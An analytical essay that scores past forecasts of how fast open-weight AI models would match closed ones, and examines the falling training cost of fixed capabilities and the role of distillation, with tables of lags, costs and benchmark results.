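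OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek V3 that December. Cloutier and colleagues count DeepSeek V3 as a match, at 94.1 to 95.5. Others disagreed. Nicholas Carlini (2025), a computer-security researcher who has collected many forecasts about AI, wrote that DeepSeek V3 did not quite reach GPT-4o. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and places DeepSeek V3 level with Claude 3 Opus, which was 9.8 months older. By late 2024 the four older benchmarks had become easy for the best models, so a small difference near the top could hide a larger difference in ability.

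| Closed model | Open-weight model that matched it | Lag in months | How firm the match is |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Mixtral 8x7B, December 2023 | about 12 | Mistral AI's own comparison |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | about 20 | Clear, but probably not the first |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 16 | Two separate measurements agree that it took over a year |
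| GPT-4o, May 2024 | DeepSeek V3, December 2024 | about 7 | Disputed |

### Altman, Sernau and the price of admission

Altman was right about small budgets, but if he meant newcomers in general, he was wrong. Mistral AI was founded in April 2023, and in July 2024 it released the weights of Mistral Large 2, which took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train by Epoch AI's estimate, nearly 70 times as many as GPT-3. It could do this because investors had given it about a billion euros. DeepSeek, also founded in 2023, had a wealthy hedge fund behind it, and Meta was one of the richest companies in the world. None of the developers that caught up had as little money as the start-up Anandan had asked about.

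Sernau was right that the gap was closing but mostly wrong about how it would close. LoRA can adapt what a model has already learned, but it could not turn LLaMA into GPT-4. Each advance in the table came from a model that a company trained from scratch, which Sernau had called "the hard path". Small models did improve a great deal. Cloutier and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, came close to GPT-4o with less than a fifth as many weights as Llama 3.1 405B. But Alibaba achieved this by training the model on 18 trillion tokens, which no volunteer could have afforded.

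Sernau also predicted that people would not pay for a restricted model when free ones were comparable in quality. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic, which sells only closed models, has added more than $65 billion in annualised revenue since May 2025. The prediction looks plainly wrong, but Sernau could reply that the free models were not yet comparable. Cloutier and colleagues provide some evidence for that reply. Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K3 scored higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on their 2026 benchmarks, but SemiAnalysis's staff still preferred Fable for their daily work.

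| Who and when | Prediction | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, June 2023 | A start-up with little money cannot compete with OpenAI in training foundation models | Those that caught up had very large budgets | About right |
| The same remark, applied to all newcomers | No new company can compete | Two companies founded in 2023 released models in GPT-4's class in 2024 | Judged it too hard |
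| Sernau, April 2023 | The gap between open and closed models is closing very quickly | The wait for open weights fell from over two years for GPT-3 to 16 months for GPT-4 | About right |
| Sernau, April 2023 | The best open models are already largely indistinguishable from ChatGPT | A larger open model released in July scored about half as much | Judged it too easy |
| Sernau, April 2023 | Cheap improvements to small models will overtake large ones | New and expensive training runs closed the gap | Judged it too easy |
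| Sernau, April 2023 | People will not pay for closed models when free ones are comparable | Closed models sell very well, but people disagree about what is comparable | Cannot be scored |
| Sernau, April 2023 | Open models will eventually eclipse OpenAI unless it changes its stance | He set no date, and OpenAI released some open weights in 2025 | Cannot be scored |

### What the forecasting sites asked

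On 28 September 2023, Metaculus, a forecasting site that combines probabilities from volunteers, opened a question on the same dispute, *Will a large language model (LLM) that is at least as capable ...* (2023). Forecasters estimated the probability that a model at least as capable as the original GPT-4 would be widely available for download before 2025. The answer was yes, and the 108 forecasters' final combined probability was 99%. This is not evidence of foresight, because Llama 3.1 405B had been available for months before the question closed.

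A longer-dated question gives a better clue to what people believed beforehand. Metaculus' *Will there be an open-source LLM with the capabilities of GPT 4* set a deadline of the end of 2026 and also resolved yes. Its 63 forecasters earned a baseline score of 22. For an event that happens, Metaculus calculates this score from the probability p that forecasters gave it:

baseline score = 100 × (1 + log₂ p)

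A forecast of 50% scores zero, and a correct forecast made with certainty scores 100. A steady forecast of about 58% would score 22. The crowd's average forecast while the question was open could have been higher, because Metaculus averages the score over time and may count the period after an early resolution as zero. These forecasters leaned the right way, but many of them must have doubted that an open GPT-4 would exist even by 2027. It arrived about two and a half years before their deadline.

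RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison (2023), in *Will there be a frontier open-source AI model on January 1*, asked whether an open-source model would be at the frontier on that date in a given year. The answer was no for 2024 and yes for 2025, and Metaculus annulled the question for 2026 before the date arrived. The yes for 2025 must rest on a fairly generous definition of the frontier, because OpenAI had previewed o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. The first capable open model of that kind, DeepSeek-R1, didn't appear until late January 2025, and it still fell short of o1 on WeirdML.

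The question *Will an open source model beat GPT-4 in 2024?* on Manifold, where people bet with play money, was too poorly worded to settle. It required an open model to beat the November 2023 version of GPT-4 on "at least X" major benchmarks, and its creator promised to specify X later but apparently never did. The rules also required a freely available "codebase", and traders disagreed about whether Meta's published weights and code qualified. One thought the answer should be no for that reason alone, and another was hedging against what the moderators might decide. The price therefore reflected guesses about the meaning of "open source" as well as about AI progress. The market ended as "N/A", so it can't be used to judge anyone's foresight.

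### Dearer to match, but sooner

In 2022, Ben Cottier expected later frontier models to be at least as hard to replicate as GPT-3. He had good reason to, because Rethink Priorities expected growing amounts of computing power to remain crucial to progress, and found that a model spreads slowly when it is expensive to train and its developer doesn't release the weights.

He was right about the expense. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the usual approximation gives:

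6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

That is about 120 times GPT-3's training compute and more than outside estimates for GPT-4, which are around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta reported 30.8 million chip-hours. At a rental price of $2 an hour, the final run would have cost about $62 million, compared with the $1.7 million Cottier estimated for OPT-175B.

DeepSeek V3 took less than a tenth of the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B, though still ten times that of GPT-3. It uses only some of its weights on each token, and Epoch AI estimates the training compute of such models by counting only the weights in use. For the earlier DeepSeek-V2, that meant multiplying 6 by 21 billion weights in use and 8.1 trillion training tokens, which gives about 10²⁴ operations. The same calculation for DeepSeek V3, with 37 billion weights in use and 14.8 trillion tokens, gives 3.3 × 10²⁴.

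Cottier was therefore right about how much replication would cost but wrong about how long it would take. In explaining what slows the spread of models, he assumed that developers who could afford the largest training runs would keep the resulting models private. Meta could afford such a run and gave the weights away. It had said that selling access to models was not its business, so it lost less by releasing them than OpenAI would have.

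Cloutier and colleagues argue that the frontier rose little between March 2023 and September 2024, and that OpenAI built GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o mainly to make GPT-4 cheaper and faster. If so, the lag was shorter partly because the leader had paused, though nobody can say how much the pause contributed. The next advance partly reopened the gap, and open models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview on a harder set of benchmarks.

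Cottier also expected outsiders to keep releasing open models in response to closed ones for at least five years, until late 2027. That forecast fits the record so far.

### A steady delay of 24 months?

In *You should forecast the future of AI*, Carlini (November 2024) invited readers to answer about 30 questions on the state of AI in 2027 and 2030, including how far the best open model would trail the closed ones. As background, Carlini stated that Llama 3.1 405B had arrived two years after GPT-4 and that this delay had been "fairly consistent" since GPT-2.

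The delay for GPT-4 was 16 months from release to release. Carlini's figure is right only if the delay is counted from when OpenAI finished training the model. Cloutier and colleagues put that in early August 2022, 218 days before the release, which makes the delay about 23 and a half months. But in his own question, Carlini counts from when the public first gets access to the closed model, so the background figure and the forecast measure different periods.

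The older models do not fit a steady two-year delay either. Two students published a full-size copy of GPT-2 after six months. Weights at least as good as GPT-3's took between 27 and 37 months to appear, or longer if counted from the end of training. These delays might average about two years, but they varied widely. Assuming a normal delay of 24 months would have overestimated the delay in the latest case by eight months.

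Carlini reviewed the answers in February 2025 and called this question one of the hardest to predict. Respondents gave wide ranges and incompatible reasons. Some expected open models to catch up because progress at the closed laboratories was slowing, while others expected rising costs to hold them back. One thought that if progress came from letting models compute for longer when answering, open developers would struggle to afford it. Carlini found that people were overconfident across the survey as a whole. On a question about programming contests, their 90% confidence ranges were so narrow and so scattered that at most half of them could contain the right answer.

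Manifold users copied the open-model question into two markets, both far too small to represent informed opinion. The market for 2027, *Delay from the best "closed-source" model release*, had two traders and an expected delay of 9.3 months. The version for 2030 had five traders and an expected delay of 21.6 months.

Both look high now. *How far behind is open-source AI?* measures the delay in almost exactly the same way as Carlini's question. In June 2026 it put the best open model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, 3.4 months behind GPT-5.4, the first closed model at its level.

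That measurement rules out a delay of 24 months or more in 2027. Any new best open model must beat GLM-5.2, so the first closed model at its level cannot be older than GPT-5.4, which dates from about March 2026. Even an open model released on the last day of 2027 would therefore be at most 22 months behind. Traders in the 2027 market put the chance of a delay of more than 24 months at 6%. The same argument does not rule out a delay that long in 2030, and traders put the chance of one at 62%. The gap could still grow that large if open developers lost their funding or stopped publishing.

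Epoch AI's study, led by Cottier, appeared in the same month as Carlini's survey and was more careful about dates. Cottier told TIME that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that the lag ranged from 5 to 22 months depending on the task, and that Epoch AI expected the gap to close rapidly. The gap did shrink, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026.

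| Who and when | Prediction | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cottier, 2022 | Later models will cost at least as much to replicate as GPT-3 | Llama 3.1 405B took about 120 times as much training compute | About right |
| The same view, applied to time | Matching them will take at least as long | 16 months for GPT-4, against more than two years for GPT-3 | Judged it too hard |
| Cottier, 2022 | Open releases will keep answering closed models for at least five years | They have so far, but the period ends in late 2027 | Cannot be scored |
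| Metaculus forecasters | An open model with GPT-4's capabilities before 2027, at about 58% or more on average | July 2024 | About right |
| Carlini, November 2024 | The normal delay is 24 months (a baseline, not a forecast) | 16 months for GPT-4 by his own definition, and much less since | Judged it too hard |
| Manifold traders on Carlini's questions | 9.3 months in 2027 and 21.6 in 2030 | 3.4 months in June 2026 | Cannot be scored |
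| Epoch AI, November 2024 | The gap will close rapidly | From about a year to about three months by October 2025 | About right |

In late 2024, many people expected Meta to close the gap. TIME wrote that Llama 4 could shrink it further if Meta released the weights, which it did in April 2025. Llama 4 disappointed, and DeepSeek did most of the catching up. Anyone who based a forecast on Meta's plans would have been right that the gap would shrink, but for the wrong reason. Anyone who looked only at the developer that had matched GPT-4 would also have missed DeepSeek, which released the next open model to come close to the frontier.

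## Why does the training cost of a given capability keep falling?

Once one model has reached a level of ability, later developers can usually reach it at lower cost. DeepSeek V3 used less than a tenth of the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B, released five months earlier, though few drops are that sudden. Costs fall because computation gets cheaper, better methods and data reduce how much of it developers need, free software saves them trial and error, and they already know that the goal is achievable.

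### What makes it cheaper

The amount of computation a dollar buys has multiplied by about 1.5 each year for six decades, according to *From AGI to ASI* (2026). At that rate, the same training run costs half as much after about 20 months, even if nobody improves the method. In 2019, Google rented out the kind of chip that trained GPT-2 for $8 an hour, with a top speed of 420 trillion operations a second. By 2024, an Nvidia H100 rented for $3.44 an hour and had a top speed of 1,979 trillion operations a second. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, an analysis of small training runs, estimates that arithmetic per dollar at top speed rose to about 11 times its earlier level over those five years.

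Researchers measure a better training method by how much less computation it needs to reach the same level of capability. A method that needs half as much has a gain of two. The better balance of model size and text that Hoffmann's team found gave a gain of about three at GPT-3's level. Most improvements are smaller. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with and without various inventions of the past decade, and most gave a gain of less than two. The gains also overlapped, so the inventions combined gave a 7.9-fold saving, rather than the 21.7-fold saving expected from multiplying their separate gains.

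Better training text may matter more than better model designs, at least for small models. Dwarkesh Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, chose one published model design and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained models on combinations of the two, using up to 10¹⁹ operations, and tested them on fairly easy questions. Replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text helped as much as a 12-fold increase in computation, while replacing the 2019 design with the 2025 design helped only as much as a 3.7-fold increase. They suspect that careful text selection helps large models less, because large models have room for poor material too. They also think newer designs were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible.

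Free software and published details mostly reduce the number of experiments a developer needs to run. Anyone training a small language model can now start from nanochat, a free program by Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI. It borrows from a public contest to train a GPT-2-style model as fast as possible, in which every record holder documents the design and the training run. A beginner can therefore build on hundreds of other people's experiments instead of repeating them. The saving is less complete at the frontier, because developers publish less. Even followers such as MiniMax and Z.ai still spend far more on experiments than on final training runs.

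Knowing that something works tells developers where to look and helps them justify the expense, though it also doesn't reduce the computation needed for the final training run. DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2's results in late 2020 but did not publish the full method until July 2021. Academics nearly reproduced the program within seven months, despite having limited information about it. Epoch AI compares such cases to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon achieved after the first had done it. Similarly, several developers built reasoning models within months of OpenAI releasing o1. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, compared with a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for o1.

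We can't tell from AlphaFold 2 how much of the academics' speed came from knowing the result was possible, because they also knew something about the design. The closest thing to a measurement is Ben Cottier's very uncertain estimate that GPT-3's example sped others up by six months.

### A simple halving model

People often combine the gains from methods and data into a single rate. If the computation needed for a fixed capability halves every h months, then after t months:

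compute needed = original compute × 2^(−t/h)

Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that h was about eight months, using hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. That is a fall of about 2.8 times a year. GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10²³ operations in 2020, so 78 months later, in November 2026, the formula gives:

3.1 × 10²³ × 2^(−78/8) ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁰

At the speed Meta achieved with Llama 3.1 405B, that much computation would take about 290 chip-hours and cost less than $600 at $2 an hour. It could train a model with a billion weights on 60 billion tokens. By Hoffmann's formula, that model would have a loss of about 2.44, compared with GPT-3's 2.00, so better data and methods would have to make up the difference.

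There is good reason to doubt the result, partly because small errors in h become large ones over 78 months. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the 2024 estimate of h as 8.4 months, with a 95% range of 4.5 to 14.3. If h is 4.5 months, reaching GPT-3's level today would take 1.9 × 10¹⁸ operations. If h is 14.3 months, it would take 7.1 × 10²¹, nearly 4,000 times as many. The formula also has no lower limit, so it implies that a single operation will eventually be enough to reach that level.

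The prediction was already too optimistic after 33 months. It implied that matching GPT-3 would take 1.8 × 10²² training operations by February 2023, but LLaMA-13B, which was somewhat better than GPT-3, took 7.8 × 10²². The drop in compute from GPT-3 to LLaMA-13B implies a halving time of about 16 months. Someone might have been able to match GPT-3 with less compute than LLaMA-13B used, so the comparison isn't decisive.

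### Seven years of GPT-2

GPT-2 allows a comparison over a longer period. Karpathy's *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*, from January 2026, estimates that OpenAI's original training run cost about $43,000 (32 chips for 168 hours at $8 per chip-hour). By then, Karpathy could spend $73 to train a model with a higher average score on CORE, a set of 22 tests on which the original GPT-2 scores 0.2565, according to Mintlify's guide to nanochat.

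| When | Training run | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's original, 168 hours on 32 Google chips | about $43,000 |
| 2024 | Karpathy's copy, about 24 hours on eight H100s | $672 |
| October 2025 | nanochat, about 12 hours on eight H100s | about $290 |
| January 2026 | nanochat, 3.04 hours on eight H100s | $73 |
| March 2026 | nanochat, 1.65 hours on eight H100s | about $40 |

The October time comes from Willison (2025), the January time from Willison (2026) and the March record from Apidog's *Train your own ChatGPT*. The last cost assumes the same rent of $24 an hour.

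From 2019 to January 2026, the cost of training GPT-2 fell about 600-fold, or 2.5 times a year. Under the halving model, it would have fallen much further. Halving every eight months would have cut the computation about 1,450-fold in seven years, and cheaper chips would have cut the price of each operation 17-fold. Training GPT-2 would then have cost less than $2, but it cost about 40 times that. Excluding the effect of cheaper chips, the cost fell about 1.7 times a year, which is a halving time of roughly 16 months.

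The fall was also very uneven. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* attributes a factor of about ten in the drop between 2019 and 2024 to cheaper chips, about three to fewer operations, and the remaining factor of a little more than two to better use of the chips. The author warns that the figures behind this breakdown could be off by a factor of four. After 2024 the chips stayed the same and their rental price hardly changed, yet the training time fell from about a day to less than two hours, nearly all because of better software and methods.

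Part of the recent speed-up came from people trying harder. For years hardly anyone had a reason to train GPT-2 cheaply, and then people began competing to do it. Some of the techniques they used probably work only at that size, and the 2024 copy matched GPT-2 on one test instead of 22. So the series shows how far the cost of an old capability can fall once people work on it, but it isn't evidence of a steady rate that will apply to larger models.

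### Why newer estimates are both higher and lower

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on one scale of capability, using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They then assumed:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the benefit of more computation and b is the quality of the methods and data. Comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe gave a k of 0.168. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. But the estimate of k is based on three Llama families with four models each, and the annual factor ranges from four using only the Llama 2 family to 20 using only the Llama 3.1 family.

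Scher (2025), in *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, measured the fall more directly by finding the first model to reach each score on the Artificial Analysis index and then the later models that did so with less training compute. The compute needed fell by a median factor of 16 a year, or about 60 by a weighted average. For single scores the factor ranged from about two to 30,000, which a critic in the comments took as a sign that the method was unreliable. An inefficient first model can distort the trend for a score. Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach one score level, and about a week later Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it with much less estimated compute, a difference too large to be a week's progress. Training for the tests may also have raised newer models' scores. After allowing for other evidence, Scher estimated that the compute needed falls by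 a factor of 20 a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 200.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviewed these studies in early 2026 and estimated an improvement of about tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. It also noted that this rate is strange, because it implies a million-fold improvement over the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek V3, whose designs are not very different.

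Gundlach and colleagues attribute part of the fall to inventions that save far more computation in large training runs than in small ones. They compared the transformer, the design behind GPT-2 and its successors, with the LSTM, an older design that reads text in order and carries forward a summary of what it has read. The transformer needed 7.9 times less computation to reach a modest target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to the large models of 2023 gives 352 times less. They estimate that all the inventions together cut computation by a factor of less than 100 at small scale but by a factor of 3,360 at the scale of 2023. The transformer and Hoffmann's rebalancing provided 88% of the larger gain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

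Their largest test models had under 30 million weights, so the 3,360 figure depends on an extrapolation across about five powers of ten. The direction of the result is easier to believe than its exact size, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that progress has favoured large scales. Studies of small models also find slow progress. Patel and Han measured a gain of 1.57 times a year for text and design combined, and the speed contest gives about 1.6 with the text held fixed. Both are close to the 1.7 in the GPT-2 cost series.

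| Estimate | What it covers | Fall in compute per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Language models, 2012–2023 | about 3× | 1.5–64× on updated data |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Frontier models on many benchmarks | 6× | 1–50× |
| Scher, 2025 | Cheapest models at a fixed score, 2023–2025 | 20× | 2–200× |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | All training, best guess | 10× | 2–50× |
| Patel and Han, 2026 | Small models, 2019–2025 | 1.57× | 1.49–1.65× |

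If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the halving model fails where people most want to use it, in predicting how little computation an old capability will eventually need. Using less computation means doing smaller training runs, where the best inventions help least. The cost of a capability probably falls quickly soon after it first appears, when the first developer's inefficiencies are easy to remove and other developers can train on the outputs of newer models, and more slowly later. That would fit both Scher's high rates of decline for recent capabilities and the slower average rate for GPT-2.

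The price of running models has also fallen. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) found that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year between April 2024 and November 2025. On a set of hard science questions, it fell by a factor of 31 a year for the highest scores and only 1.7 for the lowest. After removing the effects of competition and cheaper chips, the paper attributed a factor of about three a year to better methods. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) cites an AI Index finding that the price of matching GPT-3.5's performance on MMLU fell more than 280-fold in two years. These prices support the training estimates only loosely, because a company can make a model cheaper to run by spending more on its training.

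Scher used the 20-fold rate to make a dated forecast, and the critic replied with another. Both forecasts concern the least compute used to train a model that scores 65 on the Artificial Analysis index. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had reached that score with 3.8 × 10²⁴ training operations.

| Who and when | Prediction | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The eight-month halving time of 2024, applied to GPT-2 (a baseline, not a forecast) | Less than $2 by January 2026, allowing for cheaper chips | $73 | Judged it too easy |
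| Scher, December 2025 | About 1.9 × 10²³ operations by 29 September 2026 (80% range 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴) | Artificial Analysis rescales its index when it changes the benchmarks, so 65 no longer means the same | Cannot be scored |
| The critic, in reply | About 3 × 10²³ (80% range 6 × 10²² to 10²⁴) | The same problem | Cannot be scored |

### Cheaper does not mean closer

All this concerns an absolute claim, that yesterday's capability gets cheap. People often slide from there to a relative claim, that followers are catching the leader. The formula used by Ho and colleagues shows why this does not follow. If the leader and the follower have equally good methods, b is the same for both and drops out of the difference:

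capability gap = k × ln(leader's compute ÷ follower's compute)

With k at 0.168, a leader with ten times the compute is 0.39 points ahead. The frontier has been rising by about 0.55 points a year, so the follower is about eight months behind. Better methods can make every old capability a thousand times cheaper to train without shortening this lag, as long as both sides get the methods and the leader keeps its tenfold compute advantage.

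The follower therefore needs an advantage that the leader lacks. Cheaper chips help anyone who can buy them, and published methods help both sides because rich laboratories can also read the open literature and copy small rivals. Proof that a capability is possible favours followers, but Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold difference in compute. Even a company that understood a new model on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train its own, and the leader would keep advancing during that time. Yet open-weight models have recently trailed by only three or four months on average. Either their developers had more than a tenth of the leaders' training compute, or they gained from something else, such as distillation.

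The choice of measure also affects whether the gap seems to close. Suppose the leader's error rate on a test falls from 10% to 1% while the follower's falls from 20% to 2%. The gap in scores shrinks from ten points to one, but the follower still makes twice as many mistakes. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) proves that on any measure with a maximum, a developer with a fixed budget eventually catches up with one whose spending grows exponentially, if both benefit from better chips and methods. On measures without a maximum, such as the length of the tasks a model can complete, the leader can stay ahead forever.

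Customers mostly pay for how capable a model is compared with its rivals. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) found that in a marketplace where software developers can switch models easily, a frontier model's share of revenue halves within about twelve weeks. The model is as good as it was at launch, but rivals have released better ones. A company that matches last year's best model may therefore earn little from it.

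For a dangerous capability, the absolute cost of training matters more than the gap to the leading model. A model that can help someone build a weapon is no less dangerous because a better model exists. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that a law with a fixed compute threshold will miss more such models as the compute needed to train them falls.

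## Did distillation make copying as cheap as predicted?

Distillation lets a follower benefit from money the leader has already spent. In 2023, university groups reported using it to turn a free model into something close to ChatGPT for a few hundred dollars. By 2026, American security agencies were calling it the core of Chinese companies' AI strategy.

### How distillation works

Researchers call the stronger model the teacher and the weaker one the student. The student's developer collects questions, often by having a model write new ones from a few examples, sends them to the teacher and saves the answers. The developer then throws out answers that are garbled, duplicated or wrong, and trains the student to predict the rest token by token. The student is nearly always a model already trained on a huge amount of ordinary text.

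The original method, which Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described in 2015, uses more information. The teacher assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the student learns to match all of them. Suppose the teacher gives "cat" 60%, "dog" 30% and "fox" 10%. If q is the probability that the student gives each word, its penalty is:

penalty = −(0.6 × ln q(cat) + 0.3 × ln q(dog) + 0.1 × ln q(fox))

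If only the finished answer is available, the student gets a single word, perhaps "cat", and the penalty is just −ln q(cat). Over many answers the other words turn up in the right proportions, so the average penalty is the same, but the student needs more examples. Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open model Olmo 3, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that companies selling access to a model don't reveal the information the original method needs, so their rivals have only the text to work with.

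### ChatGPT for a few hundred dollars

*Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, March 2023) described how a Stanford team had imitated text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5. The team started with 175 examples written by people and used OpenAI's model to generate 52,000 more for less than $500. Training the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA on them took three hours on eight chips and cost under $100. The team's five students then compared the two models' answers without knowing which model had written them, and Alpaca won 90 comparisons to 89. The test used single requests, such as writing an email, and the team acknowledged that it was limited. The team also found that Alpaca often made things up, even compared with text-davinci-003.

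Vicuna followed 17 days later. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) put the training cost at about $300 and the quality at more than 90% of ChatGPT's. The training data, 70,000 ChatGPT conversations, was free. The quality figure came from GPT-4, which scored each model's answers to 80 questions out of ten and gave Vicuna 638 points in total and ChatGPT 693. Weak models can still score fairly high on this scale. The base model LLaMA-13B, which had no training in conversation, got 513 in a separate comparison. LMSYS called the test "fun and non-scientific" and warned that Vicuna was poor at reasoning and mathematics.

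Neither price includes the cost of training LLaMA. Meta had spent 82,000 chip-hours on the version that Alpaca used, or about $164,000 at $2 per chip-hour, while the Stanford team added 24 chip-hours. Still, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's Alpaca shows that OpenAI may have a problem*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on the dangers of AI, saw the low price as a threat to companies like OpenAI and expected similar projects.

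A more careful test came in May. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens, mostly of ChatGPT conversations. Paid raters judged about 70% of the best imitator's answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. Yet on exam questions, programming and trivia, the imitators did no better than before the training, and sometimes worse. The trivia scores also show when imitation did work:

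| Model | No imitation | After general ChatGPT conversations | After 6,000 trivia questions answered by ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA-13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |
| ChatGPT, for comparison | 31 | | |

With training aimed at the test, the larger model closed nearly two-thirds of its gap to ChatGPT. Training on general conversations mainly changed its style to match ChatGPT's. Before training, LLaMA used a list in 13% of the cases where ChatGPT did. Afterwards it used one in 81%, almost as often as ChatGPT did when it answered a second time (83%). The raters were apparently rewarding confident, tidy answers without checking the facts.

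Gudibande and colleagues concluded that matching ChatGPT across a broad range of tasks would take either an enormous amount of imitation data or a better base model. The models that eventually matched ChatGPT and GPT-4 did come from large new training runs.

### Better lessons from reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, which gives imitators much more to copy. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek generated 800,000 examples with its reasoning model R1 and trained existing Qwen and Llama models on them. The scores below are percentages on AIME (an American school mathematics contest), GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) and LiveCodeBench (programming). The distilled models listed are all Qwen models.

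| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Student with 32 billion weights | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Student with 14 billion | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Student with 7 billion | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Student with 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The smallest student scored three times as high as GPT-4o on the mathematics contest, but much lower on science and about half as high on programming. It had learned to solve one kind of problem without becoming a better model overall. The 32-billion-parameter student is more impressive because it came within ten points of R1 on all three tests.

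DeepSeek also tested whether a model of that size could learn to reason without a teacher. It trained a 32-billion-weight Qwen model for more than 10,000 steps with reinforcement learning, which reinforces a model's successful attempts at problems. That model scored only 47.0% on AIME. For a small model, distillation cost less and worked better, but it depended on someone first paying to develop R1.

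*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used far less data, training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 examples from Google's Gemini. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about seven chip-hours, which would cost $21 at $3 per chip-hour. The resulting model, s1-32B, scored 56.7% on the AIME math contest, compared with 44.6% for OpenAI's o1-preview. The contest has only 30 problems, so the lead amounts to three or four of them, and o1-preview was well ahead on science, at 73.3% to 59.6%.

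The $21 excludes almost everything that made the result possible. Before the extra training, the Qwen model could already solve eight of the 30 problems. If Alibaba trained it on 18 trillion tokens, as it did the 72-billion-weight version, that took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, or 11 times GPT-3's training compute. The s1 team also collected 59,029 questions and had Gemini answer every one. It then used Anthropic's Claude to grade two Qwen models on the questions, dropped those that either model could solve, and picked 1,000 from the rest across 50 subjects. The team also had to run experiments to learn that cruder ways of choosing, such as picking at random, lowered the AIME score by around 30% on average.

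Part of the score came from a technique that needed no training. When the model was about to end its reasoning, the software added the word "Wait", which made the model continue and often correct its mistakes. This raised the number of problems solved from 15 to 17.

Only 53.6% of the 1,000 examples had correct answers, so the student can't have learned much mathematics from them. More likely, it learned to work through a problem at length, using knowledge it already had from Alibaba's training. A larger set of good examples still helped. Bespoke-32B, which learned from 17,000 R1 answers, scored 63.3%, while Sky-T1, with the same number of examples from a weaker teacher, scored only 43.3%.

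### How much computation does it save?

Writing for Epoch AI in April 2026, Anson Ho considered whether distillation could make up for having a tenth of the leaders' computing power. He thought it could probably reduce the computing power needed several-fold across a broad range of abilities, and by much more on narrow tasks, but not tenfold overall. He called this a weak guess, and the evidence is patchy.

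The largest reductions in training came from the models distilled from R1. Ho found that matching their science scores without distillation would take several times as much initial training, and matching their mathematics scores would take hundreds of times as much or more. He distrusted estimates that differed so much between tests. He also believed that DeepSeek had used R1's full output probabilities, which a rival couldn't get from a closed model. But *DeepSeek-R1* describes ordinary training on generated text, so the example is more relevant to rivals than Ho thought, as long as they can obtain the original model's reasoning. OpenAI hides its models' reasoning by default, and Google began hiding Gemini's after researchers had used it in their work.

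Ho's broader evidence includes Olmo 3, which beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, and therefore about a sixth of the training compute. Ho treated this as an upper limit on the compute saved by distillation, because distillation was only part of how Olmo 3 was trained. The true saving may be even smaller. Lambert says in Interconnects that the project used millions of chip-hours to generate synthetic data, which a count of training tokens leaves out.

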